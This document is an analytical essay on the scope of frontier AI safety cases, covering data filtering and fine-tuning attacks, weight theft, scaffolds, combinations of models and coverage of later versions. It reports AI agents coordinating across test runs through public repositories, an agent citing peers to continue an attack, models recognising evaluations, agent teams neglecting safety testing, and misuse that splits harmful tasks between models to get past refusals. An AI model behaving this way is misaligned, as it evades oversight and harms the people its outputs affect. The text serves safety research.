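The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent from the final phase. A less strict version passed some of the suspicious documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

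The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, but about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within several hundred steps.

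Filtering also protected against the accidental loss of safeguards. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, a defence called circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology didn't change.

OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the material in several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that a developer has to remove nearly all the material on a subject, because a model can learn the same facts from what remains.

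*Deep Ignorance* supports a family claim against attackers with a much smaller budget than the gpt-oss study does. Its attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, that is roughly $100, or one ten-thousandth of the smallest seven-figure budget. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the team that made the hazardous-biology dataset and tests used in the study reported spending over $200,000. A budget that lists data and compute separately is therefore more informative than a single sum.

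Models trained on filtered data lacked the hazardous knowledge but could still use it when given a relevant document. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for dispositions, such as willingness to produce abuse. If so, it could help against biological misuse but would not address sabotage by the model. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions put to small models that had not been trained to act as assistants, so it is still unclear whether filtering would work as well for a frontier model.

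Researchers have still not solved the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that nobody knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines TAR and SEAM, two defences against fine-tuning. Their designers had assumed that an attacker would need fine-tuning to introduce harmful capabilities, and nobody had tested the defences against well-known attacks that don't involve it. A safety case that cited such a defence would rely on the same narrow assumption about attackers.

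### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties concerning a general-purpose model fall on its "provider", usually the company that first puts it on the market. A company that modifies somebody else's model may also become a provider. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on when this happens. According to the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, the modification must cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

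CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, explains that under the guidelines a modifier generally counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the guidelines set substitute thresholds for modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate that figure. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵ operations, where 10²⁵ is the amount of training compute at which the Act presumes such risk.

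A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The original provider may still have duties too. The one-third compute threshold applies only to other companies, since a provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model under the guidelines.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission planned no enforcement before 2 August 2026. The Commission can change the one-third figure without new legislation because the figure is in guidelines rather than in the Act.

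The modifications that worry safety researchers use far less compute than the threshold, as the figures in *Deep Ignorance* show. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens when two training runs use the same model. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens and attacked with 305 million, or about 0.06 per cent as many. To reach the threshold of a third of the original compute, an attacker would need about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as they used. The few hundred training steps that defeat most other defences would use even less compute than their attack.

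Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that few current modifications were expected to meet the one-third compute threshold. In principle, a regulator could still judge a modification below it to be significant, since compute is only an indication. Removing a model's refusals might well change its systemic risk. But a small company checking its duties will probably see that its compute was a tiny fraction of the threshold and conclude that it is not a provider.

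This rule is a reasonable way to divide paperwork, since thousands of people adapt open-weight models for harmless purposes and few could write a risk assessment for a frontier model. But it can leave nobody responsible for a threat. The original provider might say that the modified copy belongs to somebody else, while the modifier could correctly say that it hasn't become a provider. A safety case therefore can't treat the rule as proof that another party has agreed to handle the risk. Someone who modifies a model to commit a crime is also unlikely to take on a provider's duties, whatever the threshold.

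### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run and fine-tune the model without being monitored, much as anyone can when the weights are published. Any argument that safeguards make a closed model safe therefore depends on a security argument that its weights won't be stolen.

A security argument has its own boundary, because no company can defend against every attacker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, lists the groups that Anthropic's protections for its advanced models are and are not meant to stop.

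| Attacker | Within the scope of the security argument? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes |
| Cybercriminal groups | Yes |
| Corporate spies | Yes |
| Sophisticated insiders | No |
| States using new chains of unknown software flaws | No |

This summary doesn't place a state that used only known flaws either in or out of scope. An earlier wording of Anthropic's policy put states in scope if their attacks were broad and used no novel techniques. It also put ordinary employees in scope, but not insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a foreign state.

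Anthropic says no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop the attackers it has excluded. It also expects the problem to get harder as it rents computers from more providers and as motivated attackers improve faster than defences. Anthropic lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its network and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It has redacted its caveats about six of the ten without saying which, so an outsider can't judge how strong the argument is even for the attackers in scope.

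Attackers left out of scope can push a company over its risk limit on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of theft is 0.1 per cent for all the attackers in scope and 2 per cent for those outside it, and that any theft has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.00001 from the attackers in scope and 0.0002 from the others. If the company tolerates a total risk of 0.0001 a year, it would still be at twice its limit even if its security team stopped every attacker in scope.

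Assuming that every thief is equally dangerous could overstate the risk from states in some ways and understate it in others. A state that can steal a frontier model may already have a weapons programme, so the model's advice on known weapons might add little. But the state could also use the model for hacking, or lose its copy to someone else. A developer would need to assess these possibilities for each threat before claiming that excluding states makes little difference.

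Stolen weights may also have fewer safeguards than the product built on them. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block more kinds of request. Someone who stole those weights would therefore have the model behind both products, without Fable 5's extra classifiers.

Closing one route to a model's abilities can shift some of the risk to another. Anthropic tries to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers to copy some of its abilities, and it now checks customers more strictly. The company acknowledges that each measure increases the incentive to steal the weights, because other ways of getting its models' abilities without safeguards become harder.

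Anthropic at least states the exclusion explicitly. Whether that is enough depends on what its other arguments assume. If its rating for biological misuse already accounts for theft by a state, the company has considered the threat and accepted the remaining risk. If the rating relies on classifiers and assumes the weights are secure, neither the security argument nor the misuse argument covers theft by a state.

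### Whether developers must answer for derivatives

A developer could accept everything above and still say that modified copies are somebody else's problem. The case for including them in its safety argument can be set out in five steps:

1. By publishing a model, or selling fine-tuning, the developer makes modified copies possible.
2. Someone with a realistic budget could make a copy that contributes to a severe harm.
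3. The developer can foresee this and investigate it at reasonable cost.
4. No other party has both agreed to prevent the harm and got the means to do so.
5. Anyone who creates such a risk should address it before acting.

Together these imply that the developer's safety case should cover foreseeable modifications. Concluding that the developer should also be legally liable for every harm a modifier causes would require further premises about fault.

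The second premise is empirical and will be false for some models. A small model with little relevant knowledge may need such a large budget that starting from it saves an attacker almost nothing. The gpt-oss study supports the third premise, since OpenAI was able to do the work, although a developer with less money might have to borrow expertise or publish a weaker model. EU law does little to undermine the fourth premise, because someone can change a model a great deal with far less than a third of the original compute.

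Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. One objection about causation is that a criminal who trains a downloaded model to help with an attack has made a free decision that the developer neither wanted nor assisted. This is a serious reason to blame the criminal more than the developer, but a weaker reason to leave the threat out of the analysis, because Leveson already assumes the worst about the environment, including the people in it, when she defines a hazard. The objection also doesn't apply to the accidents that Qi and Betley studied, where a customer might damage a model's safety while trying to do something harmless.

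The objection gets stronger as the modifier adds more of the dangerous capability. Someone who removes a model's refusals in an afternoon and uses knowledge it already had is relying mostly on capability the developer created, while someone who spends ten million dollars teaching it new biology has added most of the capability themselves. The developer can make the cutoff explicit by stating the modification budget that the safety case covers.

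A developer has complete control over whether to publish a model but can't correct a mistake afterwards, which is a reason to analyse the risks before release. Another objection to this analysis is that nobody can control what strangers do with a downloaded file, and Leveson recommends drawing boundaries around what designers can control. O'Brien and colleagues make a related point, that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on outsiders' resources and goals. The objection is stronger against a demand that the developer foresee techniques nobody has invented, or guarantee security against every intelligence agency. In those cases the developer can only state the limit and explain why it is publishing, or storing, the model anyway.

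The most practical objection is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it could do so little after publication. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The comparison was also conservative in one respect, since the researchers had fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the competing models.

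O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months, so a stolen closed model would usually give the thief that much of a head start. The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's report, however, considers GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, about as capable as Mythos 5. If that were true for every dangerous skill, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

Marginal risk also fails as the only test when many developers use it. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some measure of dangerous capability, that 70 is unacceptable, and that developers regard an increase of 3 points as marginal. After seven releases, each scoring 3 points higher than the previous best, the best model scores 71, and every developer has passed the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer can do that by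 comparing the worst copy it can foresee with a fixed threshold, regardless of what other companies have already published.

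## Third-party scaffolds, tools and combinations of models

An outsider can make a model more capable without changing its weights. In 2025 the company Poetiq built software that checks and refines a model's answers, and ran it on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google keeps Gemini's weights private, so Poetiq could work only on the software around the model. The score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 31 to 54 per cent, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the higher score and put the cost at $30 a task.

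This is a problem for inability arguments, because their evidence comes from tests in a particular set-up. Here *c*(*M*, *s*) is the capability of model *M* at a dangerous task in set-up *s*, which includes the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and any other models involved. A test in set-up *s*₀ can show that *c*(*M*, *s*₀) < *T*, where *T* is again the unacceptable level. The argument holds only if *c*(*M*, *s*) < *T* for every set-up that a realistic attacker could build while the safety case is in force.

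### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It links that broad claim to a test score in four steps.

1. **Risk model.** The developer describes a type of attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". It starts with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
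2. **Proxy task.** Nobody can test a model on a real power station, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system. One set of exercises tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer needs evidence that the exercises predict real skill and that the pass mark matches what an apprentice can do.
3. **Evaluation setting.** The developer decides how to run the exercises. A person might work with the chatbot, or an agent might work alone or with hints from a supervisor.
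4. **Claim about the result.** The model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline in each setting, and the testers got as much out of it as the risk model requires.

Scaffolds become relevant at the third step, because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent instead of typing questions into a chatbot. They are relevant again at the fourth step, where Goemans and colleagues want testers to match a sophisticated attacker by giving the model tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning it, and improving the set-up until further work brings little gain. Testers should also watch public leaderboards to learn which techniques outsiders are using.

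The template allows less effort when the attacker is unsophisticated. This is risky because a beginner can download and use a scaffold that experts designed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 per cent of the tasks in a software benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, and 77.6 per cent with a far more elaborate scaffold.

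Goemans and colleagues include no separate claim about scaffolds that don't exist yet. They acknowledge that some people have reasons to hide their improvements, and suggest setting the capability threshold low enough that an unexpected improvement wouldn't make the model dangerous. If *s*\* is the best set-up the testers tried, the developer is assuming that no new set-up will add more than *T* − *c*(*M*, *s*\*) before the case expires. A scope statement should list this assumption and give the size of the margin.

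They also ask for monitoring of how people use the model, a procedure for revising the case, and a way to take the model offline quickly. In the template, these measures support the claim about novel kinds of cyberattack, which no one can test for in advance. The measures are just as necessary for dealing with new scaffolds for familiar kinds of attack.

A developer would now struggle to make this argument for the strongest models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The template is still useful for weaker models, and its structure would suit other kinds of harm.

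### How much the set-up changes a model's capability

Researchers tried to measure these gains before agents were common. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques of five types: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared the techniques by estimating each one's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique does.

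Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. On a programming test, one agent scaffold helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute, though it made each answer about 80 times as expensive. Many of the techniques involved some fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate because they ran no experiments themselves. But they thought the gains mattered for safety testing, and proposed a "safety buffer" in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

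More recent studies compare scaffolds directly. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reconstructed which model and scaffold produced each entry on the leaderboard for SWE-bench, a set of software problems. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 15.6 percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collected similar comparisons, including one on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) was a controlled experiment with five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general office-style tasks such as browsing and reading files. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding scaffolds let a model complete longer tasks than METR's own simple scaffolds.

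| Model | Test | Scaffolds compared | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | Nine | 29.8 points | *Coding Agents Have Converged* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Two | 9.5 points | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, level 2 | Three | 28 points | Starace |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA, level 2 | Three | 6 points | Starace |
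| Claude Opus 4.5 | Length of task completed | Two | Not significant | METR |
| GPT-5 | Length of task completed | Two | Not significant | METR |

The 28-point difference for Opus 4.7 excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, the difference is 14 points. One of Starace's scaffolds also came with different tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference. This matters less for a safety case because an attacker can also add tools.

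Within the Claude family, the most capable model gained most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. Before running the experiment, Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less as models improved. Newer models show small differences between scaffolds on the original SWE-bench, but they already solve most of it, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent there with the 100-line scaffold and 80.9 per cent in Anthropic's own set-up, a smaller difference than on SWE-bench Pro.

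A scaffold can also make a model cheaper to use. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved problem in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. An attacker with a fixed budget could make roughly twice as many attempts with the second.

The number of tokens a tester allows may matter more than the scaffold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. They also replaced older parts of each session with summaries so the model could keep working after filling its memory. Repeated submission improved scores on all five benchmarks where they studied it.

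The effect was large in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer who stopped that test at 10 million could have accurately reported that its model always failed, and drawn a false conclusion about what an attacker could do.

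Bigger budgets don't help on every task; on a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI therefore recommends plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

Scaffolds can affect a model's behaviour too, which matters for trustworthiness arguments. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models through four safety benchmarks, with no scaffold and with each of three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives each to a separate copy of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

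That average combines opposite effects. On questions that test whether a model flatters its user, the third scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the effect came from the scaffold dropping the multiple-choice options when it divided up the questions, so the scores may have changed more than the models' underlying tendencies did. Gringras concludes that developers have to test safety in each configuration. The result is also a reason not to assume that every scaffold makes a model less safe.

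### Combining models that are safe separately

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that an attacker can misuse a combination of models that each look safe alone. In one task, tested on 300 examples, the attacker tried to get working code with a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged whether each attempt succeeded.

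| Models used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B alone, in one request | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 70B alone, with the task split into parts | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together | 42.7% |

Claude 3 Opus was skilled enough to do the task but refused, while Llama 2 70B usually complied but wrote poor code. When the two were combined, Claude did the difficult part, which was harmless by itself, and Llama did the easy, harmful part. Splitting the task achieved little when Llama did all of it, so the gain came from using two models.

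The gain depended on which model was paired with Claude 3 Opus. With Llama 2 13B, the success rate was only 4 per cent. With Mistral 7B it was 49.7 per cent, but Mistral 7B succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time alone, so it could hardly count as safe on this task. The programming questions were synthetic and no security expert checked the answers, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a rise from about 3 to 43 per cent.

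Two models that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. In this example, the safety case for Claude would have been a safeguard argument, that it refuses harmful requests, and the case for Llama would have been an inability argument, that it lacks the skill. Both arguments could have been correct, but neither covered the two models used together, which had Claude's skill and Llama's willingness.

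An inability argument for the stronger model would have held up better, because a red team making that argument removes the model's refusals before testing it. A willing but weaker partner should then add little. The attack mainly threatens safety cases that rely on a capable model's refusals. An inability argument could still fail if two models with different skills can achieve more together than either could alone.

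A developer could fix the claim by saying that A is safe even when attackers can also use B. In Leveson's terms, other companies' models are part of the environment. But the number of models that attackers could combine with A keeps growing. Jones and colleagues found that the combinations generally worked better as either model improved, and they advise developers to keep testing after release because any new model could create a new risk.

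Later cases suggest that combinations don't have to involve a strong model and a weak one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker can also combine copies of a single model. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the hacking group GTG-1002 used a system of several Claude agents to get around Claude's safeguards during a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

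### Teams of agents

A group of agents can behave worse than a single agent even when nobody is trying to misuse them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. The teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's rules for ethical behaviour less closely. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but most of the difference remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

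*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In its main experiment, Claude models had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't talk to one another. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job.

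The agents' instructions were to produce a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that met the safety goal with no false alarms would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

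With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of the single agent or the same team's behaviour on another task.

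Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sepsis cases or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained the results on the news task less well. Developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, so every agent could do its job as intended while the whole system failed, as happened with the anti-theft devices on the Washington ferries.

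The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Assigning responsibility changed the result, which supports the causal explanation. But the researchers tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a trade-off, and they treated the single agent's choice as the correct one.

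The study implies that an alignment assessment of one agent doesn't cover a team of nine. The safety case's system boundary has to include the whole team, how it divides the work, and who is responsible for the result.

Sometimes even the members of the team are hard to identify. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that in tests by AISI in July 2026, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. During OpenAI's Hugging Face incident the same month, one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack. An evaluator who treated each run as a separate system would have missed both influences.

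Outside the laboratory, the agents may belong to different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law student writing about liability, points out that a main agent may pass parts of a task to specialised agents from other developers, while emerging legal rules assume a single agent. Each company might therefore have a safety case for its own agent while none has one for the combination.

### Whether a developer can test every product

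Ten scaffolds, ten sets of tools and ten partner models make 1,000 set-ups, and a popular model will have far more. A developer can't test them all and won't hear about some of them. It can still make claims about set-ups it hasn't tested, and there are two main ways to support such claims.

The first is to test with several strong scaffolds and large budgets, and to leave a margin below the threshold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds when evaluating the underlying model. It found that model rankings were similar across scaffolds on some benchmarks but very different on others, so results from one scaffold may not carry over to another.

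The differences between scaffolds give a rough idea of how big the margin should be. A developer who had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in the worst of its nine SWE-bench scaffolds would have needed a margin of 30 points to cover the best one, while a developer who had started with the best would have needed a margin only for later improvements. METR's results are encouraging because commercial products tuned by their makers for their own models did no better than simple general-purpose scaffolds. However, the products were designed for people to supervise, and METR's agents worked alone.

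A margin must cover larger budgets as well as better scaffolds. AISI's increase from 2 hours to 14 would use up most plausible margins, so the developer should raise the budget until the score stops rising and measure the margin from that score. If the model is already over the threshold, the developer needs a safeguard argument instead.

The second way is to state the conditions under which the safety case holds and monitor whether customers meet them. A developer might require a person to approve an agent's commands, or require companies that build on the model to test their finished products. A company that sells one product can test the exact scaffold and combination of models it uses, which the developer can't do for every customer.

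Monitoring works less well against an attacker who combines models. The developer of the stronger model receives only the harmless part of the work, and the harmful part may run on the attacker's own computer. Goemans and colleagues add that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

A criminal will also ignore the conditions of use, so a developer can't rely on them against deliberate misuse. The conditions are more useful for preventing accidents. A hospital that builds a team of agents to triage patients wants the program to catch sepsis, and would probably put one agent in charge of safety if the developer told it to.

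## Later model versions and the period a case covers

Developers replace their models every few months and adjust them in between, often without changing the name that customers use. A hospital that has tested its team of agents may therefore find a month later that the model behind them has changed. A safety case can take months to write and review, so it may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

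A developer may argue openly that a new version is close enough to the old one for the old safety case to apply. It may also cite the old rating in the new version's documents. Or it may update the model under the same name without changing the case, and readers will assume the case still holds.

### Four ways to state coverage

| Coverage | Example | When it ends | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
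| Fixed version | Claude Opus 4 as released | The developer changes the weights | New tools or attacks that work on the same weights |
| Model family | Opus 4 and later models trained in a similar way | A new model differs too much | Differences that nobody tested for |
| Capability ceiling | Opus 4.6 and anything less capable | A model exceeds the ceiling | A weaker model that behaves worse |
| Calendar period | Every model the company runs until 31 December | The date arrives | A large jump in capability before that date |

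A capability ceiling suits an inability argument, because a weaker model should usually fail any task that a stronger one fails. It doesn't suit a trustworthiness argument, because a weaker model can have worse goals. Applying a ceiling also requires ranking models by capability, and a later model doesn't always score higher. For example, thezvi reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent on Anthropic's CoBench test, 4.5 points more than the later Mythos 5. A case for "Mythos 5 and anything less capable" would therefore have to specify which test is used to compare capability.

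The ceiling itself can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets the company's capability thresholds, was the fifth version to take effect in under five months. thezvi points out that the threshold for new biological weapons had narrowed and now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. A developer whose case covers "models below the threshold" should say which version of the threshold it means.

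Developers can combine these limits. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes an older Anthropic policy that required a full reassessment after six months or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing that a model's performance would have required if training methods had stayed the same. One critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether either limit had passed. Without a set schedule for checking, a developer could pass a limit without noticing.

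### Anthropic's conditions for covering later models

In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) judged that Opus 4 posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Part of the evidence was about alignment, which even a little fine-tuning can change, so Anthropic warned that the conclusion wouldn't automatically extend to similar models. It listed 13 claims that the conclusion relied on, each with examples of what would cast doubt on it. These are seven of them:

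| Claim | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited the alignment of every widely used model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, including inside the company |
| The audit would find dangerous goals | A study in which a model of similar capability gets past the whole audit |
| The sabotage tests would reveal an ability to deceive | A new method that more than halves Opus 4's failure rate on one of them |
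| The model has no new abilities that undermine the audit | Reasoning gains over Opus 4 worth at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| Many people can see what the model does | A risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of it |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude | Credible reports that one relies on any language model in this way |
| Progress is gradual | Five times the reinforcement learning of the previous covered model, or pretraining gains equal to five times the compute |

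A model that triggers one of these conditions isn't necessarily unsafe, but Anthropic would have to investigate further. Rerunning part of the audit might be enough. Anthropic also exempted small "patches", meaning fine-tuning runs that it doesn't expect to change the model's alignment and that use less than 5 per cent of the compute used to fine-tune a model it has already evaluated.

Anthropic then went through the list for Opus 4.1. It ran a lighter audit that included SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found no greater cause for concern than with Opus 4 and concluded that its report covered the new model.

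For 6 of the 13 claims, Anthropic answered only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. Five of the six concern the company's security, how far it has automated its safety work, and who else relies on Claude. A new version is unlikely to affect these claims, but they can become false between releases, for example if a government starts using Claude much more heavily. A developer who rechecks the list only at each release could miss such a change for months.

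Anthropic excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from the report's scope, although it released both models before finishing the report. It thought that covering them would take at least minor revisions. Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities, and both models were better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in an audit less reassuring. Test awareness was the only reason Anthropic gave for excluding Haiku 4.5, so a scope limit based only on capability might have included that model.

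METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Opus 4.1 fell within the report's scope and that the risk would also be low for any other model within it. Its agreement about Opus 4.1 relied on details of how the model differed from Opus 4, which Anthropic redacted from the public version. METR considered the redaction appropriate, but it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model satisfies the published rule about a fivefold increase.

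METR also recommended that Anthropic predict a model's performance more often. Such predictions would help with the claim about gradual progress, because a developer that has written down what it expects can't easily explain away a surprise.

### How coverage worked in 2026

Anthropic included a similar list in its February report, with Opus 4.6 in place of Opus 4. It added a claim about its external safeguards, which a SHADE-Arena score above 60 per cent would call into question. It also tightened the exemption for patches, which had required only that Anthropic expect no change in alignment and now required "good reason" to expect no substantial change.

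The Opus 4.6 report dropped the claim that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. By then Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, though it still analysed the risk of sabotage at those companies. Dropping a claim is reasonable if the developer replaces it with an argument, but readers would notice the change only if they compared the two reports' lists of claims.

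The February report covered most of Anthropic's other models for at least one of three reasons. They had similar audit results and similar or lighter use, they were much less capable, or their uses gave them far fewer opportunities to do harm. The third reason depends on how a model is deployed, so it could stop applying even if the model's weights don't change.

Six weeks later Anthropic published a separate assessment for Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It gave less weight to experience with older models because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Some of its evidence also came from an older model. Researchers had tried to train versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be misaligned, to see how easily misalignment arises and how visible it is. Anthropic acknowledged that the use of an older model significantly limited its confidence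 that the findings would apply to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and still rated it riskier than its predecessors. Under Anthropic's method, a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Suppose an old and a new version both attempt harm once in 1,000 opportunities, but the new one succeeds 5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The risk is then five times as high, even though an alignment audit would show no change. Developers therefore can't extend a safety case to a more capable model just by showing that it behaves as well as the old one.

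In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would probably redo the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the conclusion, but it listed no conditions for later models. Redoing the analysis is a safer default than assuming the old one still applies, but Anthropic still has to judge which runs qualify, and it gave no numbers that an outsider could use to check that judgment.

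External review can lag even further behind. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is dated almost three weeks after the Mythos Preview assessment but doesn't cover that model. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion, partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Waiting can therefore strengthen the case for a given version, but that version matters less as newer models are released.

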